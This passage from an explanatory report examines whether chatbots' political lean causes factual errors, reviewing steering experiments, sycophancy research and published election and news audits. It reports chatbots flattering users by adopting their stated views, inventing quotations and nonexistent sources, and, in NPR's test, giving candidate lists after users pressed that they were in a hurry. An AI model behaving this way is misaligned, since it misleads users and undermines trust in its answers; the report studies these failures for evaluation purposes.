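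The researchers' own results limit how much of the lean an imagined academic asker can explain. They also tried prompts in which the asker was a student, an ordinary American or a retiree. If an imagined academic were behind most of the lean, these askers should have reduced it substantially, but they shifted the answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The left lean under ordinary prompts therefore seems to be real, as the researchers accept, but it is easy to override.

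They also point out that the models leaning furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative asker, which they see as evidence of sycophancy rather than fixed ideology. With only six models, that is weak evidence. Some of the correlation also comes from arithmetic, because each model's movement is measured from its starting position.

A model's answers can shift in response to a user's identity or stated views. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested these separately in 13 models, using 450 invented news items about policy. Some models responded more to a description of the user's political type, and others to an opinion the user expressed. When the user gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. A test that varied only the user's party could therefore miss a model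 that responds mainly to opinions.

Multiple-choice questions may also make a model appear to lean politically, because they rule out a balanced answer. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the released version of Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences to complete, including "Abortion access in America should be". It completed the political sentences in a consistently balanced way. A model that picks the left-wing option when it has to choose may therefore show no lean when it can write freely. A model's description of its own politics is also unreliable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models placed themselves in the political centre even though their answers to individual questions put them on the libertarian left.

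### Opinions can shift while facts stay the same

None of these studies shows that a model gives different facts to different users. A chatbot could favour lighter regulation of companies when talking to a conservative and stricter regulation when talking to a progressive, yet give both the same figures on what regulation costs.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B tended to agree with users on matters of opinion but rarely agreed with false views about well-known facts. Buchan told the model in some conversations that the user held a certain view, and in others that the user held the opposite view. On seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with both views, 93% of the time on average. On six topics with clear answers, such as whether the Earth is flat or round, it agreed with the false view less than 6% of the time.

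A model can learn the shape of the Earth from its training data, but it has no record of an assassination that happened after its training cutoff. The asker's politics might then have more influence on its answer. *ConsistencyAI* found that factual answers were less consistent on contested topics, which would fit this explanation, though competing sources could also explain the inconsistency.

Anyone studying whether political lean causes errors should measure both with the same user and the same kind of prompt. Otherwise, a tester might measure a left lean with an anonymous questionnaire and then blame that lean for errors the model made while adapting to a conservative user.

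### Training for truth can change a model's lean

A model's political lean and its accuracy could be related without the lean causing errors. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that the influence could even run the other way, from accuracy to lean. They studied reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to prefer high-scoring ones.

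The researchers trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones. They used four sets of statements, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. Each of the 12 resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic in each pair. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was usually bigger in larger models.

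Political content in the training data doesn't explain the result. It made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of each of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. They also tested whether writing style could explain the result, using a simple program that looked only at short sequences of words. Style could explain it for the everyday facts but not for the other three sets.

The models' preference for left-leaning statements was strongest on labour unions, but they preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxation. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so differences in how it expressed left-wing and right-wing views may have affected the scores.

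If training for accuracy also moves a model to the left, left-leaning models could make fewer factual errors even if their lean has no effect on accuracy. A ranking of chatbots by lean and error rate therefore can't show whether one causes the other. Fulay and colleagues warn that it may be hard to make models both truthful and politically unbiased, but they didn't test whether removing a model's lean makes it less accurate.

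### Giving a model a lean by training it on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closest to changing a model's lean and then counting its mistakes. They made four partisan versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, by training it further on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. This generally moved a model's opinions toward the lean of the text, though most shifts were small. The researchers then trained all the versions in the same way to detect misinformation and tested them on items that PolitiFact had rated.

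The left-trained versions caught more of the misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more of it from left-leaning ones, while the right-trained versions did the reverse. For example, both right-trained versions missed a false item about Donald Trump and crime that the left-trained ones caught, and both left-trained versions missed a false item quoting Bernie Sanders that the right-trained ones caught.

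| Version of RoBERTa | Average accuracy on true and false items |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% |

This is good evidence that partisan training text can skew a model's mistakes, because all the versions had the same starting point and the same later training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of lean itself, because training on partisan text also changes the model's knowledge (k in the earlier definition of bias) and which writing styles are familiar to it. A version trained on left-leaning news might label more falsehoods from left-leaning outlets as true because the writing resembles its training text, regardless of its political lean. Sorting items into true and false is also a different task from telling a user whether someone was assassinated.

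An instruction can change a model's attitude without changing its knowledge, as in the experiment on claims about national leaders. But a model that follows such an instruction may only be imitating that attitude.

### Steering a partisan direction inside the model

Steering offers a way to change a model's lean without retraining it or telling it what to think. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic writing, then strengthen or reverse it while the model writes:

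h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is the partisan pattern (called a direction), and α sets how far and which way to push.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The direction correctly sorts a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94% of the time. Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. When steered to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive health insurance. When steered to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and wrote that the Republican congressman Mo Brooks had predicted a large tax increase.

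Tam couldn't find a source for the Brooks quotation or others like it. The model invented quotations whether it was steered left or right, usually attributing them to a real person on that side. Steering it left also produced made-up statements attributed to public health figures such as Anthony Fauci. This suggests that partisan steering can affect which falsehoods a model produces. But Tam didn't count factual errors, so the study doesn't show whether steering made them more common. The model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction instead of strengthening it, so some of the inventions may be unrelated to political lean.

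The steering was imprecise, too. When pushed to the right on repealing Obamacare, the model still argued against repeal. Removing the direction didn't always make the text neutral. For example, the answer on Medicare for All still sounded conservative. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam tried pushing narrower patterns, including one linked to attacks on President Biden. This changed the text from the original Llama model but had little effect on the version that Meta had trained to be a helpful assistant. A tester therefore has to check that the steering changed the model's lean before counting errors.

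### What steering could prove

A steering experiment could provide strong evidence about cause because it would change a model's lean while keeping the training data, cutoff, questions and evidence the same. Suppose a tester asked about matched recent events with search off and got these hypothetical results.

| Steering | Denies events that help Republicans | Denies events that help Democrats | Denies nonpolitical events |
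|---|---|---|---|
| Toward Democrats | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| None | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| Toward Republicans | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Random direction, same strength | 43% | 39% | 41% |

The gap between the first two columns moves from +20 points to −20 as the lean changes, while the denial rate for nonpolitical events stays the same. A training cutoff or a difference in coverage couldn't produce that pattern, because neither changes between the rows. If steering in any direction had raised all three error rates, the tester would conclude that the steering had damaged the model overall.

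Such damage is a real risk. Buchan also steered Llama 3 8B to be less sycophantic. The model agreed less with users' opinions, as intended, but its agreement with true statements also fell by 20%. It became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism. A tester who looked only at political questions might mistake this general drop in agreement for bias.

An unbalanced set of claims could produce the same mistake. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* used 3,547 fact-checked statements, and 62% of those by Republicans were false, compared with 44% of those by Democrats. If steering made a model answer "false" every time, the model would seem more accurate on Republicans' statements, even though it treated both parties the same.

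Adding a lean to a model can show only that a lean can cause errors. To find out whether the model's existing lean causes them, the tester would have to find a setting at which its opinions are balanced, then check whether the four-point gap between the parties in the table's unsteered row shrinks. But a model's lean may not lie along a single direction, so steering along one might not remove all of it, and a remaining gap wouldn't prove that the lean had no effect.

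No published study appears to have steered a chatbot's political lean and then counted its factual errors about each party, although researchers have built most of the tools to do so. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered models' politics in several languages but measured the effect on their opinions, not their factual accuracy. *IDEEA* (2026) used one method to steer truthfulness and political lean separately, but did not measure how changing the lean affected truthfulness.

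Outsiders can run that experiment only on models whose internal workings they can access, such as Llama. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders this access to the models behind ChatGPT, so only the company could steer the version that denied Charlie Kirk's death. A positive result in Llama would show that a political lean can make a model deny real events, but ChatGPT's denial could still have had another cause.

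## How well do published audits rule out other causes?

Journalists, advocacy groups and AI companies have tested how chatbots handle politics, and most of the outside testers reported errors or a slant. To judge whether a result points to a cause, we need to know how the auditor chose the questions and whether they treated the parties evenly. We also need to know the test dates and search settings, who graded the answers, and whether the auditor included a nonpolitical comparison and repeated the questions.

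Three recent audits count factual errors. *Introducing NewsBench* describes how the start-up Forum AI graded more than 12,000 answers about the news. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) presents a 100-question test by the research group Just Facts. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on a study of voting information conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

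Two conservative outlets relied on a handful of questions. The Washington Free Beacon's *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’* examines how chatbots classified Charlie Kirk's killing. Fox News criticised answers about Graham Platner, then the presumptive Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Maine. Two more tests scored political arguments instead of facts. The Washington Post ran one, reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran the other, reported in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

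| Audit | Questions and party balance | Nonpolitical comparison | Dates and search | Grader | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts on many subjects | Other subjects, unmatched | Recent news, cited sources scored | AI judges calibrated on a bipartisan panel | About one answer per prompt and chatbot |
| Just Facts | 100 questions, about two-thirds aimed at left-wing falsehoods | None | Versions and cited sources recorded | Its own answer key | One round reported |
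| IFPG | Real voter questions | None | October 2026, partly through a developer interface | Hired researchers | Study still running |
| Washington Free Beacon | Leading questions, a few about each side | None | Wording quoted, versions not given | Its reporters | Only after it contacted the companies |
| Fox News on Platner | One question about one Democrat | None | Versions not given | Fox itself | None reported |
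| Washington Post | More than two dozen policy questions | None | Developer interface, fixed instructions | A reporter, then an OpenAI model | Five |
| OpenAI | About 500 prompts with five slants | None | Search excluded | An OpenAI model | None reported |

### Error rates and lean in NewsBench

Forum AI prompted ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and its AI judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. On elections the figure was nearly 36%, and for Grok nearly 52%, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story from May that The Star carried. The audit's 90% failure rate for election answers counts partisan lean and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors, so it isn't an error rate.

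The judges scored lean separately from accuracy, which makes this audit more useful than most.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Neutrality failures, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | About 16 to 1 |
| Gemini | 25% | About 5 to 1 |
| Claude | 41% | About 13 to 1 |
| Grok | 43% | About 1 to 4 |

ChatGPT's neutrality failures were the most one-sided, yet it made the fewest factual errors. Claude's were nearly as one-sided, but it made factual errors in more than four times as many answers. If a left lean were the main cause of factual errors, the two products' error rates should have been much closer. But this comparison covers only four products, and the ratios measure the direction of the neutrality failures, not how many there were.

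Errors outside politics also suggest ordinary causes. Claude made an error in 43% of its answers about finance and markets, about the same as its overall rate. Many of the financial mistakes were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a date off by one day. Since Forum AI didn't match financial prompts with political ones for difficulty, this comparison can't show how many of Claude's political errors had ordinary causes.

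To find the direction of the factual errors, someone would have to label each one by the party it helps. Forum AI's examples suggest this is possible. In a comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes that exaggerated how badly the United States compares with other countries, which would suit an argument for more public spending. Claude also attributed two quotations by Adelita Grijalva to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. That looks like a mix-up caused by the shared surname and doesn't obviously help either party.

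Forum AI came close to a party reversal with a pair of prompts, one about the claim that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other about the claim that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim the prompt contained. ChatGPT's answers show an asker effect or sensitivity to wording, not a fixed lean.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that it trains Claude to be even-handed and that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The other three companies didn't comment. Forum AI could respond by releasing the prompts, answers and individual judgments, including those on which its Republican and Democratic experts disagreed.

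The judgments matter because AI judges graded most of the answers. Forum AI adjusted these judges until they agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time. The remaining disagreements must be concentrated somewhere, perhaps in the scores for neutrality or in particular kinds of answer. If the judges had wrongly found an error in 14% of accurate answers, ChatGPT's error rate could hardly have been as low as 9%. If the disagreements were concentrated in answers that favour one party, they could distort a comparison between the parties while barely affecting the overall error rate.

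### Just Facts and the answer key

Just Facts tried to measure whether a chatbot's false answers match the left's misconceptions or the right's, which Forum AI had left out. It wrote multiple-choice questions about facts that one side or the other gets wrong. One question was whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student had risen or fallen since 2000. It has risen, and Just Facts says that Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders claimed otherwise by leaving out federal money. Another was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation. It doesn't, although President Trump has said it does.

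The group fixed its analysis plan before creating the test accounts, which limits its freedom to choose a convenient measure afterwards. It also used a fresh browser and an anonymous email address, so the chatbots were unlikely to tailor their answers to a known user.

| Chatbot | Correct on right-wing falsehoods | Correct on left-wing falsehoods | Implied wrong answers, right and left |
|---|---|---|---|
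| ChatGPT 5.5 | 94% | 75% | 2 of 33, 17 of 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 76% | 3 of 33, 16 of 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 81% | 3 of 33, 13 of 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 84% | 9 of 33, 11 of 67 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers, which are consistent with a split of 67 questions about left-wing falsehoods and 33 about right-wing ones. Just Facts was right to compare percentages, because the test had roughly twice as many questions about left-wing falsehoods. For that reason, even Grok repeated more left-wing falsehoods than right-wing ones by raw count.

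Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. A gap at least this large would arise by luck about 3% of the time, according to an exact test on the implied counts. But Just Facts tested four chatbots, and if their results were independent, at least one would look this unusual by luck about 11% of the time. The results suggest that ChatGPT did worse on the questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods, but they are weak evidence that the other three chatbots treated the two sets differently.

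Even if the gap were certainly real, it would have several possible causes, including a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. An expert on school funding might find one question on the subject easy and another hard for reasons unrelated to politics. Just Facts could reduce this problem by writing pairs of questions on the same subject, using the same official data, with each question's true answer inconvenient for a different party.

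The chatbots may have answered from memory, rather than from a web search, more often than their citations suggest. Of the 419 sources they cited, 104 were web pages that didn't exist, and Just Facts found no sign that 86 of those had ever existed. A chatbot that copies addresses from search results should rarely invent them. Some answers may therefore be wrong because the chatbot didn't search the web, but Just Facts didn't compare answers with search on and off.

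Just Facts also supplied the answer key, and many of the questions come from a question bank it had already put online. Grok and Claude cited the group's own website for some of their answers. This needn't be a problem for published statistics if the question defines the quantity precisely. Other disputes are harder to settle with a key. In a follow-up outside the 100 questions, Claude wrote that real-world evidence had overturned a small, statistically insignificant excess of deaths in the vaccine arms of covid trials. Just Facts called this a left-wing falsehood because it considers randomised trials better evidence than observational data. Claude then agreed, but a chatbot's agreement with a confident user doesn't settle how to weigh medical evidence.

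The multiple-choice format probably raises the scores of all four chatbots. In Suzgun and colleagues' test on same-day BBC News reports, the best systems scored 11–13% lower when they had to answer without options. Just Facts acknowledges that its precise wording may have made the answers easier to find. The article doesn't include replies from the companies.

### Political violence and the Platner story

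The Free Beacon's questions about Kirk were leading, since they asked chatbots for an assassination with a right-wing motive. But its reporters also asked about political violence on the other side, which makes the test more informative than the Kirk questions alone. When they asked Perplexity whether the attempts on Trump's life were left-wing violence, it responded that the authorities had not clearly categorised them that way. It labelled Melissa Hortman's killing "indeed an example of right-wing violence", although the Free Beacon points out that the alleged killer's ideology was unclear. If the evidence of motive was equally uncertain, Perplexity applied a stricter standard for calling violence left-wing than for calling it right-wing.

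That is the strongest part of the article, but the events weren't matched. The suspects left different evidence, and news outlets may have described one motive more confidently than the other. The Free Beacon complains that prominent outlets still called the motive for Kirk's killing unknown after prosecutors had described the suspect's politics. A chatbot that accurately summarised those outlets would have repeated their mistake. That error would reflect poor sourcing, and possibly a political slant in the sources, but it wouldn't be evidence about the model's own lean.

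Gemini's most obvious error was to say that some researchers had identified Kirk's assassination, which took place in September, as the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident of the first half of 2025. Gemini probably combined a finding about January to June with a killing that happened later, which is a simpler explanation than political bias. The Free Beacon made a smaller error of its own by dating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol to 2020, and that mistake isn't evidence of the outlet's politics.

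The article also disputes ChatGPT's statement that left-wing assassinations are "exceptionally rare" in contemporary US history. It cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found more left-wing than right-wing terrorism in 2025 for the first time in three decades. Both statements can be true, because ChatGPT's is about successful assassinations over many years and the report's is about terrorism of all kinds in part of one year. To show that ChatGPT was wrong, the Free Beacon would have had to count assassinations over the longer period.

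Google said its engineers couldn't reproduce Gemini's original answer. After the Free Beacon asked for comment, Gemini named Hortman's killing instead of Kirk's, and Perplexity gave an accurate answer about Kirk's suspect. The companies may have corrected the products, or the answers may have varied by chance. A dated transcript of ten fresh attempts, made before the reporters contacted the companies, would have helped distinguish these possibilities. It would also have addressed Google's statement, since failing to reproduce an answer later doesn't show that a chatbot never gave it.

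The Platner test concerns omissions. Someone Fox doesn't identify asked several chatbots for the latest major developments involving Platner, shortly after Fox had published more of his old Reddit posts. According to Fox, Grok credited Fox's reporting, while Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude "largely ignored" the controversy. But all three mentioned something about his online past. Gemini referred to scrutiny of his "past online footprint" after four favourable items. ChatGPT said that old Reddit posts were back at the centre of the campaign but gave no details. Claude mentioned an older post in which Platner wrote that he had become a communist.

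These answers left out information that many voters would want, but they didn't deny that the posts existed. Fox was judging whether its own recent story counted as a major development, and search systems might not have ranked that story highly yet. The remarks were also sexually explicit, so training against crude content could have made the chatbots vague. A better test would also ask about a Republican candidate who had made equally explicit remarks, reported by a left-leaning outlet the same week. If the chatbots repeatedly described the Republican's remarks but only alluded to the Democrat's, training against crude content wouldn't explain the difference.

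Google replied that it designs Gemini to be neutral, which describes a goal but doesn't explain the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't replied when Fox published its story. The Media Research Center, whose staff commented on the answers for Fox, later produced its own report on Platner. That report covered Apple News and Google News, where the group found no stories about his controversies between November and May (Hallas, 2026, *Google and Apple News suppressed Platner stories for months*). Google disputed the findings (Pariseau, 2026, *Google Tries, Fails to Rebut MRC Special Report*). Whoever is right, a news aggregator's selection of headlines is not evidence about how a language model answers questions.

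### Wrong dates for voters

The IFPG study has the least controversial subject. The consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voter questions, and in October 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The deadlines there are the same for Republicans and Democrats, so a false one has no obvious partisan message.

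Ordinary error could still affect the parties unequally. If a chatbot made more mistakes about rural counties, it would probably mislead Republican voters more often, while more mistakes about big cities would probably affect Democratic voters more. The published error rates aren't broken down by place, so they don't show whether this happened. A researcher could compare error rates for strongly Republican and strongly Democratic counties of similar size in the same state, where the same rules apply. Even then, the rates might differ because some counties have clearer official websites.

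The label "outdated or inaccurate" also covers different failures. A chatbot might repeat a deadline from 2024 because it didn't search, or it might find this year's page and misread it. To tell which happened, an auditor would need the pages the chatbot retrieved as well as its answers.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Meta had made a similar objection to an earlier election study, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, calling the analysis "meaningless" because it used APIs. What users see can differ from what an API returns. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says that ChatGPT will display voting information from a partner organisation, Democracy Works, when people ask about voting, and a test of the model alone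 could miss this. IFPG answered the objection by comparing Claude's API and web answers, and found them comparable. Publishing that comparison would let others check whether the errors matched too.

NPR separately tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates to a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five at first declined to say whom to vote for. After two or three prompts, some saying the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent. The safeguard therefore failed for both sides, and the lists followed preferences the users had stated.

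OpenAI said the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. Anthropic said its two lists followed the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of a September sample of US conversations. Those points concern how often voters receive such lists. NPR could fairly reply that people ordinarily tell chatbots they're in a hurry, and that a rule against recommending candidates should still hold when they do. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, Meta cited its general spending on safety, and SpaceX, which runs Grok, didn't respond.

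### Arguments in 30 words

The Washington Post asked models about disputes such as the death penalty and the electoral college, and a reporter marked each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies that model as GPT-5.5 and reports 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Even Grok and Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

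The Post's instructions limited each answer to 30 words. That leaves room for a recommendation but little for an opposing argument, so the test partly measures what a model leaves out when it has to be brief. A model that leaves out one side far more often still shows a lean, and Gemini included both sides within the limit. But the percentages shouldn't be taken to represent what people see in ordinary conversations. The Dartmouth and Stanford research that the Post followed used the same instructions with a longer limit.

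Some questions also had no obvious conservative answer, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. A model that gives only arguments against conquest gives a view that many Republicans share, even if the scoring counts those arguments as left-leaning. The Post could test how much this matters by recalculating the results using only questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree.

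OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results, and Google said it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post has a good reply, because it asked every question five times, found the shares fairly stable and published its code. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers ran a longer test, putting 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July 2024 until the November election. Anthropic objected that the Post's test didn't reflect normal use and that Claude usually has more room for context. The Post could address that objection by running the same questions without the word limit.

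OpenAI's own evaluation from October 2025 reached a more favourable conclusion about earlier models. The company wrote questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A version of GPT-5 scored each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's rhetoric, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotional ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

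None of the five faults is a factual error, so an answer could falsely deny an assassination in a calm, balanced tone and score well. OpenAI also excluded web search, so the evaluation can't detect the search failures that probably produced some of ChatGPT's false denials.

Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than strongly worded conservative ones. That might reflect a political asymmetry in the models, or the liberal prompts might have been more provocative. In OpenAI's published example about the border, the liberal prompt describes children dying while seeking asylum, and the conservative prompt describes an invasion. The difference can't count as evidence of political lean until someone rates the emotional force of both sets of prompts.

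OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in real use show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the estimate is a poor guide to bias in the ones that are. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of political answers, and if one in 1,000 were, it would equal 10%. OpenAI could make the estimate much more useful by publishing the rate among political answers alone.

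### Who chooses the questions and grades the answers

Fact-checkers select claims that seem important, doubtful or widely shared, so an audit that uses their claims tests a sample selected in the same way. Full Fact drew its questions from claims it was already checking. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in May 2026. Because all ten were false, the test can't detect when a chatbot wrongly denies a true claim.

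Taking questions from several sources makes any one organisation's choices matter less. *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a Reuters Institute study of the 2024 British election, took 100 questions from two fact-checking organisations and from election guides by BBC News, the Daily Telegraph and public bodies such as the Electoral Commission. Suzgun and colleagues instead based their questions on each day's BBC reports, so the questions followed the news, but BBC editors had chosen which news to cover.

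Advocates have a stronger incentive to report only the failures. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 10% of questions concerning each party. Someone who asks it 20 questions about one party has an 88% chance of finding at least one error to publish, and so does an opponent who asks 20 about the other. Each could sincerely present a real error as proof of bias. Readers need to know how many questions the auditor asked as well as which answers were wrong.

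A question can also have no correct answer. In *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska's Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, published on the Media Research Center's website, Ruiz (2026) criticises Claude for failing to say which of two political tactics was "dirtier": a Democrat endorsing a Republican, or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a Republican senator. Claude's reluctance to choose isn't a factual error, though it may frustrate a reader.

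Critics of Republicans make comparable mistakes. An analysis published by Brewminate had five chatbots check only President Trump's most repeated claims, and reported that the chatbots discredited all of them. The verdicts may have been right, but the test included no claims by Democrats, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots judge both parties by the same standard. The analysis also treated agreement among the five as protection against bias because different companies had built them, but chatbots that learn from much of the same public text can make the same mistake.

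The same problem arises when one model grades another. Imagine a chatbot that makes 100 errors favouring Democrats and 100 favouring Republicans. A grader with a left lean might catch 70 of the first group and 90 of the second, so the chatbot would appear to favour Republicans. A right-leaning grader could produce the opposite result from the same answers. In general:

observed ratio = true ratio × (share of pro-Democratic errors caught ÷ share of pro-Republican errors caught)

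Each ratio here is pro-Democratic errors to pro-Republican errors. An auditor can estimate the two shares by having a politically balanced group grade a sample of answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

OpenAI's evaluation is the most exposed to this problem, because GPT-5 thinking graded itself as well as other OpenAI models. The company also wrote the standard and the reference answers. The grader found faults in those reference answers, so it didn't simply approve whatever OpenAI produced, but neither the grader nor the company would notice a blind spot they shared. In the Post's test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reporter on 98% of answers. This suggests that the model applied the reporter's categories faithfully, but another reporter might have drawn them differently.

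Forum AI's bipartisan panel better protects the grading from one person's politics. *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains that the company revises its grading criteria when experts disagree, then calibrates its AI judges on both the experts' verdicts and their reasoning. Experts from both parties can still share assumptions, such as which news outlets are reliable. Forum AI also promotes its grading technology as a product, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots need outside evaluation, while OpenAI has an interest in showing that they don't.

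### What each kind of audit can support

A dated transcript can establish that an error or omission exists. The Free Beacon's article does this for false statements about political violence, and the Media Research Center's report does it for the denials of Kirk's death. Neither can show how common the errors are. Fox's Platner test supports only the narrower claim that some answers left out details of one story.

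Audits with a defined set of questions can show that errors are unequal. The IFPG study is evidence that some chatbots gave wrong voting information far more often than others. NewsBench supports a similar conclusion about news, if its grading is accurate. Of these audits, only Just Facts compared factual errors by political side, and it provides tentative evidence of a gap between the sides for ChatGPT on the questions it was asked. The Post's test and OpenAI's evaluation can show unequal treatment of arguments, but neither measures how often a model gets facts wrong.

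To explain why errors are unequal, an auditor has to change one possible cause and keep the others fixed. IFPG did this on a small scale when it compared Claude's web and API answers. The Post repeated its questions, which made chance a less likely explanation for its results. None of the seven audits isolated search, training cutoff or party by changing it alone. Forum AI could start by recording, for the answers it already has, the date of each event and the party that each factual error helps. That would show whether errors about events of similar age tend to help one party, but not whether political bias in the model caused the pattern.

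## What would a rigorous attribution study need?

To attribute a chatbot's factual errors to partisan bias, a team would have to choose which events to ask about before seeing any answers, change one suspected cause at a time, and test enough events to tell a real gap from chance. No published study appears to have done all of this, but researchers have tried most of the methods separately.

### Choosing the events

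Researchers should draw events at random from a fixed index of news stories that they can't add to. The index could include every American story that at least three of ten named outlets, chosen for political balance, reported on the same day. That way no single newsroom would choose the stories, unlike in the BBC-based test by Suzgun and colleagues.

The main sample should exclude Charlie Kirk's killing. It is a well-known test case only because ChatGPT denied it happened, so including it would add an error the team already knew about. The team can test it separately, along with Maduro's capture.

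Before anyone runs a model, a panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats should label each story by the party it helps. If the panel can't agree on a story, as might happen with one about Maduro, the team should leave it out of the party comparison and report how many stories it dropped.

The team then builds matched sets of eight claims, all from the same month and similar in coverage and improbability. A set about resignations, for example, might include a Democratic mayor's resignation, which helps Republicans, and a Republican mayor's, which helps Democrats. The team would match each with a nonpolitical resignation, such as that of a company's chief executive. The set would also include four equally believable but false reports of resignations, two about mayors and two about executives.

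| Factor | Versions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Party helped | Republican, Democratic | The event |
| Truth | True, false | The claim |
| Subject | Political, nonpolitical | The event |
| Timing | Before or after the model's measured cutoff | The month, and so the whole set |
| Evidence | Search off, search on, article supplied | Only the set-up |
| Wording | Five phrasings, the same for all eight claims | Only the question |
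| Stated asker | None, Republican, Democrat | Only the question |

Combining three evidence conditions, five wordings and three askers gives 45 answers about each claim, or 360 for each set. For a false claim, the supplied article should report something incompatible with it, such as the mayor chairing a council meeting a week after the supposed resignation.

A rigorous study would also need to match the articles it supplies to the models. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries toned down the partisan stances in news articles, but unevenly. The researchers read a sample of the articles and traced at least part of the unevenness to how the articles had expressed those stances.

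### How many events?

Power is the chance that a study detects a gap that really exists. With the usual targets of 80% power and 5% significance, the number of events needed for each party is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates for the two parties' events, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two targets. Telling a 20% error rate from a 25% one takes about 1,090 events per party, and telling 20% from 30% takes about 290.

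Using the nonpolitical partners as a check takes more events. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of the political events that help Republicans, 20% of those that help Democrats, and 20% of the nonpolitical partners in each group. To show that the 10-point excess is specific to politics, the team has to subtract the nonpolitical gap from the political gap. Because all four error rates are uncertain, this takes about 540 events in each of the four categories.

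Asking about the same event many times is a poor substitute for more events. If a chatbot denies a resignation once, it will probably deny it again, so the second answer adds little information. The number of independent answers that a set of repeated answers is worth is:

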